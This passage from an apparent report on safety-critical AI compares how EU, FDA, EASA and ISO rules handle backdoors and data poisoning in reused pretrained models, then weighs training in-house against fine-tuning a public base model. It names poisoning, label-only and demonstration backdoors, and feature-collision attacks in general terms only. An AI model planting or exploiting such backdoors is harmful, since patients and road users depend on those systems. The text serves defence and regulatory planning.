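| Guidance on AI devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Recommendations | How the maker developed the model, how it controls security risks, and how well the finished device works |
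| Concept paper from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Guidance | An assessment of the effects of reusing the model, and an analysis of functions the aircraft doesn't need |
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Voluntary specification | A safety argument based on data, design, tests and monitoring in use |

The AI Act is the most explicit about attacks. Article 15 names "pre-trained components used in training" as something that attackers may manipulate, and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to such manipulation. The Act also requires the maker to document which third-party models it used and how it changed them. A medical software company could meet these requirements by recording the base model's origin and hash, running its own scans, and testing the product after fine-tuning.

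The Act also requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to give the maker the information it needs. But this duty doesn't apply to most components released free of charge under an open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A specialised tissue encoder probably isn't one, so its developer may have no duty to answer the company's questions.

The original Act applies Article 15 to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Makers should check which dates are in force. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which mostly follow their own EU safety laws.

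The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices lists data poisoning among the security threats that makers should consider. US law also requires makers of internet-capable devices to list their software components, including open-source ones. The list helps hospitals find vulnerable software, but it may not identify which base model was fine-tuned for the device.

EASA addresses reuse more directly in its 2024 concept paper. It asks applicants to find the functions of an off-the-shelf model that the aircraft doesn't use and prepare to switch them off. This is sensible for a model that can recognise 1,000 kinds of object when the aircraft needs it to recognise only runways. A backdoor is also an unused function, but the applicant can't switch it off without knowing it exists. EASA proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.

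ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two older vehicle safety standards, one on faults and one on systems that work as designed but perform badly. A carmaker has to argue that its AI is safe enough and support each step of the argument with evidence. That is difficult if the developer of the base model won't describe the model's training data. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under separate cybersecurity rules, such as UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers.

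Rules can also slow down repairs. Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the maker described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. The FDA has a similar arrangement, the *predetermined change control plan*. A maker could use one to get approval for retraining on new slides by a fixed method with fixed tests. Replacing the whole base model is a much larger change and may need a new application. A maker can prepare for a quick replacement by testing a second base model before it needs one.

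### Training in-house or using a public base

A manufacturer that pretrains its own model instead of using someone else's weights knows what data it used, can repeat the training, and can give regulators a complete record. Attackers also can't download the model to practise on, which makes feature collisions and adversarial inputs harder to design.

A hospital may be able to afford the computing needed to train its own encoder. Training the tissue encoder CTransPath took 12,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The main obstacle is data, because a hospital with a few thousand slides can't produce an encoder as good as one trained on slides from many hospitals. A less accurate model would miss more tumours in everyday use, and for most hospitals that certain harm outweighs the unknown chance of a backdoor in an encoder trained elsewhere.

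A model trained in-house can still be attacked in other ways. The attack by Zhao and colleagues needs only false labels, and Li and colleagues put their backdoors in examples of robot movements. A company that buys labels or collects images from the web still depends on outsiders, and its own employees can tamper with the weights. It may also have fewer people looking for problems than a popular public project.

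Many independent groups can examine a public base model, compare copies and warn each other, but a model can have millions of downloads without anyone having searched it for backdoors. Useful evidence would include a signed original file, a detailed account of the training data, and published tests by outside groups before and after fine-tuning. Even when a model has been well examined, attackers can study the same unchanging files and prepare attacks against them.

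The choice should therefore depend mainly on how much suitable data the manufacturer controls. A large carmaker with millions of its own road images can reasonably train its pedestrian detector from scratch, especially since He and colleagues found that pretraining made little difference to object detection given enough labelled data. It could still use a detector built on a public pretrained model as an independent check.

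A hospital or small device maker will usually do better with a documented public encoder that it fine-tunes and tests on slides its own staff have labelled. If it can afford a second classifier, that classifier should use a base model from a different developer, and a pathologist should examine every slide on which the two classifiers disagree.
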